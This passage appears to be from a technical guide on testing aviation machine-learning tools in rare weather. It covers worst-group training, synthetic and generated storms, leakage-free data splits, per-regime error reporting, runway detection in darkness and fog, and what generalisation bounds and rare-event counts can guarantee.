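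The MLEAP Consortium tried to correct unbalanced data for a drone collision-avoidance system. Most entries in the system's table of instructions are "do nothing", so a network trained on the table gets relatively few examples of turns. The consortium retrained one network with a loss that gave less weight to "do nothing". It also trained a version with extra points interpolated between neighbouring entries that had the same turn instruction. For example, if the instruction is a weak left turn at intruder speeds of both 200 and 201 feet a second, a new point is added at 200.5 with the same instruction.

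Neither attempt brought a clear gain in generalisation. The team compared the networks using nine generalisation bounds. Each bound is an upper limit on how much higher a model's average error could be on all inputs than on its training data. After training, eight bounds were the same for all three networks. The ninth rose from 2.2 to 2.5 with the weighted loss and to 5.2 with the extra points, which means a weaker guarantee. The team thought the methods might still make the network more stable.

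This is weak evidence against reweighting in general. The bounds concern average error, which mostly reflects "do nothing" cases, and the network's training error was already small. Comparing errors on the turns alone would have been more informative. The MLEAP Consortium also warns that the added points change the data's distribution and may introduce bias, so experts have to validate them.

### Training for the worst group

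Newer methods aim directly at the group on which a model does worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the largest group loss. Training then looks for the model settings θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g. A model can't do well by this measure while failing in freezing rain, however rare freezing rain is.

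The gains can be large. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) used income data in which one group made up about 1% of the records. Accuracy on the worst group was 8% with ordinary training, 56% with group DRO and 61% with the paper's own variant. However, the small group still contained 555 people, far more examples than the four ice storms in the adviser's data.

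*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) compared several methods on two image tasks. One was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, although most training pictures of waterbirds had water in the background. The other was to recognise blond hair. The researchers trained only the last layer of a standard image network, and other studies have reported higher figures for most of these methods.

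| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, birds | Worst-group accuracy, hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 42% |
| Equal numbers from each group | 63% | 75% |
| Group DRO | 65% | 76% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced held-out data | 81% | 85% |

Retraining the last layer keeps everything else the network has learned and changes only how it combines that into an answer. Hill and colleagues found that this worked mainly because the held-out data were better balanced between groups than the training data, and that there was no improvement when the balance was no better. Their experiments didn't support their initial suspicion that it worked because of how networks represent familiar data. Since the method needs better-balanced data, it can't help the adviser unless the developers hold back some ice storms for it, which leaves fewer for training and testing.

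Developers don't need equal amounts of data from every group. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated how a simple theoretical classifier would perform after training on many mixes of four groups. The balanced mix gave an average group accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%. They also calculated which change to the current mix would raise accuracy fastest, which is not always a step towards balance. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, report cases in which leaving a group out of the training data made no difference to performance on that group. They propose that the effect depends on how separate the groups already are inside the pre-trained model. A small trial with different amounts of freezing-rain data could therefore save developers an expensive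 collection effort.

Octadion and colleagues mainly studied whether a model's stated uncertainty is reliable for rare groups. Their models gave a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. For one ordinary model, the sets included the right answer for 89% of all images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group, instead of one for all, raised the worst group's rate by up to 34.5 percentage points without retraining.

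This fix also needs held-back examples. With n examples from a group, the method ranks the model's errors on them from smallest to largest and uses the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With four examples, that position is five, but there are only four errors. The method needs at least nine examples, and hours from the same storm don't count as separate examples. For freezing rain, the adviser's only valid range would include every possible landing rate.

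### Simulating weather and traffic

Some missing conditions are easy to simulate exactly. Developers can simulate a five-hour-old forecast by replacing an hour's forecast with the one issued five hours earlier. The weather and the number of aircraft that could land stay the same, so the right answer doesn't change. Developers can also imitate a frozen sensor by repeating its last reading. These changes take almost no work, and they fill gaps in the system-health part of the ODD, which few archives cover.

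Simulating an ice storm with a closed runway is much harder, because the developers need to know the right landing rate as well as the weather. A physics-based weather model can produce the storm. A traffic simulator then calculates how many aircraft can land, using rules about spacing, braking and snow clearance. Suppose all arrivals use one runway and the simulator assumes 150 seconds between landings on ice. It will allow

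3,600 / 150 = 24

landings an hour. If the crews and controllers would really need 180 seconds, the right figure is 20. A model trained on ten thousand such storms would learn 24 very reliably. Developers should therefore first run the simulator on real ice storms, and on real closures in ordinary weather, to see whether it reproduces the recorded rates. They can also vary the uncertain assumptions between runs so that the training data reflect how little is known.

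The design of a simulation can also leave gaps. In the near-collision data that Stefani and colleagues examined, the pilot's aircraft automatically followed the system's advice from about 30 seconds before closest approach. Its climb rates probably clustered around the few that the system can advise, which may explain why so many climb-rate bins were empty. The recordings spanned about 150 seconds of time to closest approach, but the ODD covers only 40, so some of the recorded data fell outside it. Developers can avoid much of this waste by starting from the list of missing combinations and writing a scenario for each.

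### Rendered fog, rain and snow

Camera systems need pictures of bad weather, which developers can make by adding fog, rain or snow to pictures taken in clear weather. The usual formula for fog mixes the original brightness J of each point with the brightness A of the fog:

I = J e^(−βd) + A (1 − e^(−βd))

Here d is the distance to the point and β measures how thick the fog is. If visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 550 metres, a runway marking 275 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast.

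The formula assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that the developers know the distance to every point. Real fog is patchy, runway lights glow in it, and water collects on the lens. Rendered rain and snow have similar problems and also require changes to the scene, such as reflections on a wet runway or markings hidden by snow. A model may learn to handle the artificial effect but still fail in real weather.

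The AIR-VIEW network did well on artificial foggy roads but badly on real airport cameras. Much of that gap came from the difference between short and long visibilities, but the result is still a reason for caution about synthetic data. The MLEAP team trained aircraft-damage detectors on altered copies of photographs and found that this did not improve results as much as expected.

To find out whether rendered images help, developers have to train the model with and without them and test both versions on the same photographs of real bad weather. A test on rendered images alone can't show whether the model will work in real fog. Adding rendered images can also reduce performance in clear weather, so the comparison should include photographs from clear days.

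### Turning Hurricane Fiona into another Sandy

Weather generators can produce storms that have never occurred. In 2012 Hurricane Sandy turned unusually to the west and struck the US East Coast. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for a small change to the weather of 22 September 2022 that would have made Hurricane Fiona do the same instead of going north to Canada.

They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines equations of motion with a learned component. It is differentiable, which means that a computer can efficiently calculate how a small change in any starting value would affect the forecast. The search begins with the real starting weather from ERA5. It runs a two-day forecast, measures how far the result is from the desired storm, and works backwards to find which changes to the starting weather would reduce that distance. It makes those changes slightly larger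 and repeats the process 1,000 times. This method is called gradient descent, and here it minimises a loss with three parts:

J = (z − g)² + (αᵢ/N) Σ (T − T₀)² + (αₜ/N) Σ (Z₁ − Z₀)²

The first part compares z, a measure of air pressure near Sandy's landfall point at the end of the forecast, with g, a target for a very deep storm. The second compares the altered starting temperatures, T, with the real ones, T₀, to keep the changes small. The last penalises large jumps in the pressure pattern in the first hour, from Z₀ to Z₁, because an unbalanced starting state produces them.

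The search moved the storm towards the mid-Atlantic coast in the first 100 to 200 rounds, then strengthened it in later rounds. The final storm had a central pressure of 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940 hPa. Most of the effect came from changing a trough in the jet stream, which then merged with the hurricane. Changing only the hurricane mainly delayed its movement north. The method also produced Sandy-like storms from four other hurricanes, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

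The storm's strength depends heavily on αᵢ, the penalty for changing the starting weather. Hakim and Agrawal describe the choice of αᵢ as arbitrary.

| Penalty for changing the starting weather | Lowest pressure |
|---|---|
| None | 896 hPa |
| Standard | 919 hPa |
| 5 times the standard | 940 hPa |
| 10 times the standard | 950 hPa |
| So high that nothing changes | 976 hPa |

A planner can therefore get almost any storm in this range by choosing the penalty, but the result doesn't show how often such a storm would occur.

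### Judging whether a generated storm is possible

A search for extreme results will also find the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly turns some unusual starting state into a very deep storm, gradient descent will move towards that state. A storm that looks realistic on a map may still be such a mistake, so developers need checks that don't rely on the same model.

Hakim and Agrawal ran higher-resolution versions of NeuralGCM from the same altered initial weather. The storm appeared within one grid cell of its original position, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. This agreement is encouraging because each version has its own learned component, but the versions share a design and were all trained on ERA5. Running the case in a high-resolution physics-based model would be a stronger test, which Hakim and Agrawal leave for later work.

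They also compared the crucial trough with weather-balloon records. Its lowest temperature 36 hours into the forecast was −22 °C. The record low for that date and hour is −21 °C at Wallops Island and −20 °C at Sterling, both in Virginia, although Sterling has recorded −23 °C two days earlier in the season. The trough is about as cold as any on record for the time of year, so the storm is unlikely but not obviously impossible. Developers should make similar comparisons for combinations of variables.

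Another sensible check is whether the starting changes are small enough. Lancelin and colleagues, who add small random changes to the pressure field in a climate simulator, tested several sizes to avoid unphysical jumps. Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of about the same average size as those in their solution, and none came close to the position or strength of the storm in that solution. This shows that the storm needs a very specific change, but such a change may still be possible, because 1,000 random attempts cover very little of what the atmosphere could do.

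The model's main weakness is its grid spacing of roughly 300 km, which is far too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Its unaltered forecast gave Fiona a final pressure of 976 hPa, but the real storm's pressure was about 930 to 935 hPa. The researchers don't know how the missing core affects their results. They suggest training AI weather models on generated storms, but haven't tested whether that improves forecasts of real ones.

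For aviation, such a storm is currently more useful in a planning exercise than as a training record. A region's airports could use it to work out where aircraft would divert if all the airports closed at once. Training the adviser would require crosswinds at one runway and the number of landings that controllers would have accepted, which the generated storm does not include.

### Removing a condition from the ODD

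If none of these methods gives the developers enough evidence, they can tell users not to use the tool in that condition. This is honest if the exclusion is prominent, the tool can recognise the condition in time, and the user has a workable alternative. Excluding freezing rain from the adviser's ODD could meet these requirements. It would affect about four hours a year, when the manager could use the printed table instead.

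The exclusion has to cover every hour the missing data affect. Runways can stay icy for hours after freezing rain stops, so the developers should exclude those hours too. The adviser also looks six hours ahead, so if it checks only the current weather, it may recommend 40 landings for an hour in which freezing rain is likely. It should withhold advice for any hour when the forecast shows more than a small probability of freezing rain. This will also remove some hours that turn out dry, and the developers should report how many.

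Excluding thunderstorms would be much harder to justify, because the manager needs good advice most in those hours. It would nevertheless improve the reported score. If the adviser fails in 20% of thunderstorm hours and 2% of all others, its overall failure rate is

0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 2.4%

When thunderstorms are excluded, it falls to 2.0%, although the model is the same. A manager who has relied on the adviser all year would also have to work without it in the hardest hours, with little recent practice. Developers should therefore report the excluded hours' share of delays and diversions as well as their share of time, and say what evidence would let them include the condition again.

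### Keeping synthetic data out of the test result

Before repeating, simulating or generating any data, the developers should set aside some real rare events for testing only. If they instead repeat each freezing-rain hour fifty times and then randomly put a fifth of all rows in the test set, every freezing-rain hour in the test will almost certainly also have copies in the training data. A model that has memorised those copies will get a perfect score.

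The reserved events must also stay out of every tool that produces training data. An ice storm no longer provides an independent test if the developers tune the traffic simulator on it or use it as the starting point for generated storms. The same applies to a neighbouring airport's record of that storm. Each record's label should give its origin and, for synthetic data, the real event it is based on, so that a reviewer can trace these connections.

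Developers should report results on real and synthetic events separately. If the adviser does well in 980 of 1,000 simulated ice storms and fails in both real ones, the combined score is still 97.8%. A high score in simulation may only mean that the adviser has learned the simulator's rules, such as 24 landings an hour on ice. Simulated storms can still expose failures, but the evidence that the adviser works in ice has to come from real storms.

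## Testing on weather, seasons and airports left out of training

Developers often make a test set by picking a fifth of the records at random. This works if the records are independent, but neighbouring hours of weather are not. A random pick puts some hours of a storm in the training data and others in the test data, so the test mostly measures how well the model handles storms it was trained on. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into training.

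### How one storm ends up in both sets

The four ice storms at the invented airport lasted 10, 6, 4 and 2 hours. If each hour has a 20% chance of going into the test set, the developers can expect about 4.4 test hours of freezing rain. For a test hour from a storm of m hours, the chance that at least one other hour of the same storm is in the training data is

1 − 0.2^(m−1)

The chance that a test hour has at least one other hour from the same storm in the training set is 80% for the shortest storm, 99.2% for the four-hour storm and almost 100% for the other two. The average over all 22 hours is 98%. Nearly every test hour therefore has a matching training hour with similar weather, the same snow crew and much the same landing rate.

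A model can get a good score by memorising these neighbours. Suppose the landing rate stays constant during each storm and the adviser identifies a storm by its air pressure and wind direction. On a random split, it will almost always give the right rate. If the developers leave a whole storm out of training, the adviser has no memorised rate for that storm and might fall back on the average of the other freezing-rain hours.

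| Storm left out | Actual landings per hour | Average in the other storms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 12 | 20 | 8 too many |
| 6 hours | 20 | 15 | 5 too few |
| 4 hours | 18 | 16 | 2 too few |
| 2 hours | 24 | 15.6 | 8.4 too few |

The average error is almost 6 landings an hour, compared with about zero on the random split. The most dangerous error is in the longest storm, when the adviser would have accepted 20 aircraft an hour but only 12 could land.

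Leakage can also happen before the data are split. If developers use the whole archive to fill in missing values, rescale variables or find weather regimes, the test period influences the training data. *Setting the Standard* (2025), a guide to preparing climate data, therefore recommends first splitting the data into continuous blocks of time. In one of its examples, removing a trend calculated from the full record, instead of from the training period alone, made temperatures in the test period 54% cooler.

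### How far scores fall on new storms and later years

In *RainCheck*, Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on predictions of daily rainfall at 35 weather stations in Bangladesh. One model used only the station and the date to predict whether it would rain the next day. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen wet day a higher probability of rain than a randomly chosen dry one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

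The model scored 0.889 on a random split, but 0.835 when trained on records up to 1999 and tested on 2005–2014. A table of how often it rains at each station at each time of year scored 0.859. For each test record in the random split, about 80% of the other stations' records for the same day were in the training data, so the model could learn that a particular date was wet. The inflated score was higher than that of any model tested on later years, including those that used the previous week's rainfall.

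Leakage can also make developers choose the wrong model. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok, 2026) compares two sets of inputs for predicting power cuts in US East Coast counties on 28 days of widespread outages. One set is ordinary weather variables from ERA5, and the other comes from Prithvi WxC, a large AI model trained on global weather. The table gives the average error in the predicted number of customers without power.

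| Test data | ERA5 inputs | Prithvi WxC inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the records | 1,807 | 1,720 |
| One state left out | 2,186 | 2,530 |
| One date left out | 2,766 | 3,347 |

The Prithvi inputs looked better on the random split but were clearly worse on new dates. A developer who used only the random split would have chosen them.

When the model predicted the percentage of customers affected using ERA5 inputs, leaving out a state raised the average error only from 6.0 to 6.1 percentage points, while leaving out a date raised it to 7.8. One likely reason is that a hurricane that hits several states stays in the training data when only one of them is left out. Even leaving out one date may be too lenient a test if a storm lasted two days.

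The models consistently beat a simple baseline only for hurricanes, and only on percentages. This baseline predicted the average of the test data, which no forecaster could know in advance, so failing to beat it is less serious than it sounds.

A random split does not always inflate scores. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a survey of 2,047 data sets, finds it adequate for typical data without a time structure. Splits by short blocks of time can also work. *SwAIther-Precip* (2026), which adds local detail to AI rainfall forecasts for Switzerland, split its data by week and compared the result with a split by year. On data from 2023, the weekly model had an error score of 0.533 and the yearly model 0.507, so the weekly split had not given its model an advantage. Errors on wet weather were 13 times as large in summer as in winter, which explained most of the differences between test periods.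 Developers should therefore measure leakage by comparing splits on the same test period, because a higher error in another year may only mean that the weather was harder to predict.

### Choosing what to leave out

Each way of splitting the data answers a different question about the adviser.

| What the developers leave out | Question the test answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random hours | Can it fill gaps in weather it has mostly seen? | Overstates performance on new storms |
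| Whole episodes | Can it handle the next storm of a familiar kind? | Few episodes of rare weather |
| A season | Does what it learned in the rest of the year carry over? | Harsher than normal use if every season is in the final training data |
| A weather regime | What might it do in a kind of weather it has never met? | The next unfamiliar regime may differ from the one left out |
| The latest year | Will it still work after recent changes in traffic, equipment and climate? | The year may contain no rare weather |
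| An airport | Will it work at a site that supplied no training data? | A nearby airport may share the same storms |

For the adviser, the most useful basic test leaves whole episodes out of training. With four ice storms, the developers can train four versions, each on three storms, and test each version on the missing one. They can then test on every storm, and no version trains on some hours of a storm and is tested on others. The results measure the training method rather than the final model, which will learn from all four storms. If the developers adjust the method until the results look good, they will need a fifth storm for an independent test.

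Anyone splitting data by weather episode also has to decide where an episode ends. Thunderstorms on three successive afternoons may belong to the same hot spell, so putting them in different sets would still leak information from training into testing. A gap between the training and test periods helps, and Alve and colleagues left five years. Short records leave little room for such a gap. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), which had three years of data, instead assigned whole dates at random and used only forecasts that ended on the day they began. This keeps hours of the same day in the same set, but a storm that lasts past midnight can still end up in both sets.

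Testing on the latest year is closest to how people will use the tool, but that year may not include the rarest weather. If ice storms occur independently at an average of 0.8 a year, the chance that a given year has none is e^(−0.8), or about 45%. The developers therefore need both tests.

Leaving a regime out of training works the same way as deleting strong cyclones from a weather model's training data. It needs the same control, a second model trained with an equal amount of data removed at random. The adviser's developers could leave out all sea fog and then test on it, to see whether the adviser has learned that fog always clears after sunrise.

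To test at a new airport, developers should leave both the airport and the test period out of the training data. Alve and colleagues did this with groups of stations, training on other stations up to 1999 and testing on the missing ones from 2005. If the adviser does badly, developers should then measure how much local data it needs. *Learning to Land Anywhere* did this by comparing its adapted models with one trained from scratch on all of Dublin's data.

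### Reporting results by regime

Even a sound split can give a misleading result if developers report only one average. In the table, which uses invented figures, the adviser's developers compare two versions on a year left out of training. A recommended rate is "wrong" if it differs by more than four landings an hour from what the airport could handle, and "unsafe" if it is wrong and too high.

| Regime | Hours (episodes) | Wrong rates, old version | Wrong rates, new version | Unsafe rates, old version | Unsafe rates, new version |
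|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 7,008 (96) | 105 (1.5%) | 70 (1.0%) | 20 | 12 |
| Fronts | 1,489 (95) | 45 (3.0%) | 37 (2.5%) | 12 | 10 |
| Thunderstorms | 175 (50) | 28 (16%) | 44 (25%) | 10 | 33 |
| Fog | 35 (12) | 5 (14%) | 5 (14%) | 2 | 2 |
| Snow and ice | 53 (9) | 8 (15%) | 8 (15%) | 3 | 3 |
| All | 8,760 | 191 (2.2%) | 164 (1.9%) | 47 | 60 |

The new version has a better overall score because it makes 43 fewer mistakes in settled weather and fronts. In thunderstorms it makes 16 more, and its unsafe recommendations more than triple. If the managers care most about safety, they should reject it, although they might keep its improvements for settled weather. They could have spotted the problem from the total number of unsafe recommendations, even without the breakdown by weather, which is a good reason to score the errors that matter to the decision.

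These counts depend on an estimate of what the airport could have handled. For hours when controllers held the rate down, testers have to rely on expert judgement and should report the results separately.

In the table, the worst regime's error rate rises from 16% to 25%. In a longer list, the worst score can be bad by chance. Suppose developers report 20 combinations of conditions with 10 independent hours each, and the adviser's true error rate is 10% in all of them. The chance that at least one combination shows an error rate of 30% or more is about 77%. A bad result in a small group is therefore a reason to collect more cases before concluding that the model fails there.

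Each score needs an interval that allows for this uncertainty. Treating the 175 thunderstorm hours as independent would give the new version's 25% a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. If errors tend to cluster within storms, the number of storms, 50, is a better measure of the sample size, and the margin is about 12 points. Developers can estimate the interval more directly with a bootstrap. They draw 50 storms at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Alve and colleagues used a bootstrap that drew whole years instead of storms.

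Both versions were tested on the same storms, so the developers should compare them storm by storm. If the new version did worse in 14 storms, better in 4 and equally well in the rest, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. This is much stronger evidence of a decline than the two separate intervals provide.

For combinations of conditions, the number of cases is often more informative than the percentage. An entry such as "Low visibility with a closed runway: 2 hours, 1 episode, no errors" shows how little was tested, while "0% errors" alone suggests stronger evidence than one episode can give. Combinations with no test hours should stay in the table, labelled "untested".

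Testers should also compare the adviser with what people would use without it, which is the printed table of standard rates. For predicting wet months, Alve and colleagues found that a station's usual rainfall for that month was right 88.4% of the time, and no model beat it by more than 0.8 percentage points on later years. If the printed table does better than the adviser in ice storms, the manager should use the table then.

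### Aviation models across airports and weather

The visibility forecasts in *Physics-Informed Lightweight Machine Learning for Aviation Visibility Nowcasting Across Multiple Climatic Regimes* illustrate why results should be reported separately for each airport. The model predicts whether visibility will be below three miles. At each airport, Cerda Castillo trained it on the first 80% of the record and tested it on the rest. These are some of the results for forecasts two hours ahead.

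| Airport | Cases of low visibility | Missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago | 2,243 | 198 (9%) | 2,241 | 0.977 |
| New York JFK | 931 | 212 (23%) | 459 | 0.958 |
| Atlanta | 422 | 109 (26%) | 251 | 0.958 |
| London Heathrow | 1,424 | 808 (57%) | 458 | 0.945 |

The model misses more than half of the low-visibility cases at Heathrow, even though its AUC there is almost as high as at JFK. AUC measures only how well the model ranks cases, while a warning depends on whether the predicted probability passes a threshold, here 0.5. Lowering the threshold at Heathrow would catch more cases but also produce more false alarms. Overall accuracy is no more helpful, because the model is right 93.4% of the time at Heathrow and a model that never gave a warning would be right 92.6% of the time.

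At Atlanta in 2023–2024, the model predicted 367 of 511 low-visibility cases three hours ahead, compared with 75 for the official airport forecasts. This comparison favours the model because it uses the latest observations, while the official forecasts are normally issued every six hours and are designed for planning. A simple rule that also used the latest observation would be a fairer baseline.

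The same study includes one test at an unseen airport. A model trained to predict rain at San Francisco had an AUC of 0.79 at Santiago, where a locally trained model reached 0.90. The San Francisco model handled pressure correctly but not wind, because weather systems rotate the other way in the southern hemisphere. Removing an airport's coordinates from the inputs would not prevent this error.

Visibility estimates from photographs also become much less accurate at new sites. Mourning and colleagues trained a standard image network on SSF, a set of real outdoor photographs. Its average error was 1.22 miles on that set but 3.72 miles on images from the FAA's weather cameras. Artificial images therefore don't fully explain why the network trained on artificial fog failed. Mourning and colleagues suggest differences between the cameras, such as field of view, as a possible cause.

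The flight-delay model in *Queue up for takeoff* put 92.7% of US cases in the correct one of five delay classes, but only 82.6% of European cases. Its inputs are overlapping groups of three flights by the same aircraft, so a random split can put the same flight in both training and test data. The paper reports equivalent accuracy when all of an aircraft's flights on a given day stay in the same set. This suggests that repeated flights didn't inflate the score, but two aircraft delayed by the same storm could still be in different sets. The shared data also had no weather-delay field, so the overall score can't show how well the model would do in storms.

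Studies of airport capacity, the quantity closest to what the adviser needs, often test models at the airports that supplied the training data. Wu and colleagues, for example, built a separate model for each of their 30 airports. *A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations* (2025) reports average accuracy of around 80% for arrivals and departures at Frankfurt over a sample of 26 days. That sample contains about 2,500 quarter-hour predictions, but they cover no more than 26 days of weather.

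*Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024), a case study of JFK alone, estimates the chance of a go-around, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. Airlines and pilots differ in when they decide to go around, so a model that works at JFK would need testing at other airports, preferably with separate results for gusty wind and low cloud.

The model that performs best on average may also be the wrong choice for rare cases. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data with a Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2026) compares two ways of predicting how aircraft climb. Groups of neural networks did best for common aircraft types such as the Boeing 737-800, which had more than 20,000 recorded flights. Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates a curve and its uncertainty, were generally better for rare aircraft types. The same could be true of rare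 weather, though the study didn't test this. If the adviser's developers find this pattern, they could use different models for fog and settled weather.

### Runway detection at night and in bad weather

Camera systems that find the runway during an approach have more public test data than arrival-rate tools. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) contains mostly synthetic images based on Google Earth, along with hand-labelled frames from real landings. Its successor, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), has about 110,000 images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. It reserves about half the airports for testing, so that a model can't succeed by recognising a runway from its training data.

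Bougacha and colleagues also tested models on image sources left out of training. A model trained only on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane pictures but poorly on every other source. Models trained on four of the five sources came close to one trained on all five, so variety in the training images helped. All the test images were still synthetic and showed good weather, so a high score on LARD 2.0 is evidence about how a model handles new airports but not about how it handles fog. They plan to add night, clouds and bad weather.

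Another experiment tested the edge of the ODD, using runways seen from slightly outside the permitted approach angles and positions. A model trained only on runways inside the ODD still found 4,632 of 8,178 such runways. After training on both kinds, the same type of model found 7,808, but its score inside the ODD fell because the test counted many of the extra detections as false alarms. Developers should decide in advance whether detecting a runway just outside the ODD counts as a success or a mistake.

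Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, tested a runway detector on real images taken in daylight and darkness. They trained it on 1,000 real daytime images, then tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night-time images from eight airports left out of training. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds the runway, marks its position accurately and avoids false detections.

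| Training images | Day score | Night score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real daytime plus synthetic day and night | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| The same mixture, with a method that makes the network represent real and synthetic runways alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The score fell by more than 43 points at night, which a developer who tested only by day would have missed. Synthetic night images recovered most of the loss, which is encouraging for rare conditions, but the night score stayed well below the day score. The real images of each airport look much alike, so 200 pictures from eight airports amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests. The night scores differ by less than a point, which is too little to justify choosing one method over another. Fog and snow may also be harder to imitate than darkness, because runway lights still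 show the runway's shape at night.

Research on cars covers more kinds of weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared a vehicle detector in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness, and found it least stable at night. However, test sets of real bad-weather images are often small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one of them, Foggy Driving, has 101 images. It adds that most studies report average precision rather than results at the confidence threshold a system would use. As with the visibility forecasts, a detector may rank its detections in fog well but miss many objects because its confidence falls below the threshold. A test of a landing system should therefore report how many runways the system missed at the threshold it actually uses.

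### Why surviving noise is not the same as handling new weather

Some stress tests make the inputs steadily worse to measure how quickly performance falls. Developers can add random errors to a wind reading, remove a sensor or make an image foggier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) scores a drone detector at ten levels of simulated fog, and repeats the test with three brightness settings for the fog to check whether the conclusion depends on how the fog was simulated. Separate scores for each level are more useful than an average because they show where performance starts to collapse.

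A sensible stress test for the adviser would replay held-out storms with increasingly old forecasts. If the adviser gave unsafe rates in 6% of hours with a fresh forecast, 8% with a three-hour-old one and 25% with a six-hour-old one, the developers should consider lowering the six-hour limit on forecast age in its ODD.

Stress tests can also examine decisions based on predictions. Wu and colleagues used their capacity forecasts to plan ground delays, which hold aircraft at their departure airports when the destination will be too busy. They then reduced the airports' capacities to simulate wrong forecasts. A plan designed for the worst of many capacity distributions close to the forecast performed up to 15.6% better than an ordinary probabilistic plan. This is evidence that cautious planning can limit the harm from a bad forecast. But Wu and colleagues assume that capacities at different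 airports vary independently, while a large storm would reduce several at once.

Most noise tests assume that the right answer stays the same. If the true visibility is 300 metres and the sensor reads 290, the airport can still land 24 aircraft an hour, so the adviser's recommendation should hardly change. In new weather, the right answer may change. On a clear morning with icy runways, the adviser would recommend 40 landings an hour, although the safe rate is 20. It would still pass the noise test, because small errors in the temperature and wind readings would not change its recommendation.

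An adviser that always recommended a rate of 40 would pass every noise test, because its answer would never change. Stability is also undesirable in some conditions. At a visibility limit of 550 metres, the right rate may change sharply within a few metres, and an adviser that smoothed over the change would be wrong on both sides of the limit.

Mathematical proofs of robustness have the same limit. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues explain in *MLEAP Final Report* that most properties developers can currently verify are local, except for models with few inputs. A proof might establish that the recommended rate changes by at most two landings when visibility is within 50 metres of a recorded value. The proof would cover every possible error within that range, which random noise tests can't do. But it wouldn't show that the original recommendation was right, or what the adviser would do in a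 storm far from any record.

### What generalisation bounds can guarantee

Generalisation bounds, which the MLEAP team used to compare its drone networks, limit how far a model's average error can rise on new cases. A simple textbook version is

R ≤ R̂ + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

R is the model's expected error rate on new cases, R̂ is its error rate on the training data, and n is the number of independent training records. N is the number of models that training could have produced, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The bound is weaker when N is larger, because one of the possible models is more likely to fit the training data by luck.

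Suppose each adjustable number in a network, called a parameter, can take 2^16 values. With 43,800 records, treated for now as independent, and δ = 5%, the bound adds this much to the training error:

| Parameters | Added to the training error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 36 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | More than 1,000 percentage points |

The last figure is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Large networks often do well on new data, so the bound greatly overstates their error and isn't evidence that they fail.

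Researchers have developed tighter bounds, and the MLEAP project tried a selection of them on its aviation tasks. Galibert and colleagues report that the bounds could give precise limits for moderately sized networks, which adds confidence that results on the test data will persist. The bounds were inconclusive for deep networks. Their behaviour also depended on the network's design, so conclusions from one network could not simply be applied to another. Some measures based on the size of a network's parameters were negatively correlated with generalisation, so they tended to favour models that did worse on new data. The report recommends adding other evidence, including statistical tests, simulations of different scenarios and careful analysis of errors.

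Rare weather creates a more basic problem, whatever the size of the network. Standard bounds assume that training and service records are independent draws from the same distribution. Hours from the same storm are not independent, so n is smaller than the number of rows. The mix of conditions also changes. Suppose the adviser gives wrong rates in 20% of low-visibility hours and 2% of all others. With low visibility in 0.5% of hours, its error rate is

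0.005 × 0.20 + 0.995 × 0.02 ≈ 2.1%

In a foggy January with low visibility in 10% of hours, the model's error rate rises to 3.8%. A guarantee of at most 3% that was correct for the mix of conditions in the training data would fail that month, even though the model had not changed.

Developers can adjust for a known change in the mix. If p and q are the shares of each condition in training and in service, and the error rate within each condition stays the same, the overall error rate can rise by no more than

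d = ½ Σ |q − p|

In this example d is 9.5 percentage points, so the guarantee weakens from 3% to 12.5%. But the developers will know January's mix only when the month is over. The correction also stops holding if new landing aids or icy runways change the right answer for the same inputs, because the error rates within conditions then change.

The bound also applies only to the average error, so an adviser that failed in every hour of freezing rain could easily stay under 3%. The developers could calculate a separate bound for freezing rain, but n would then be about four. Even if they fixed the model in advance, so that N = 1, and kept all four storms for testing, the formula would add 61 percentage points to the observed error rate.

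## How many rare events a safety claim needs

If the adviser makes no errors at all in a test, the developers can calculate a somewhat tighter limit than the 61 percentage points that the general formula gives for four storms. Say it fails in a share p of ice storms, and the storms are independent. The chance of getting through n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

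p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

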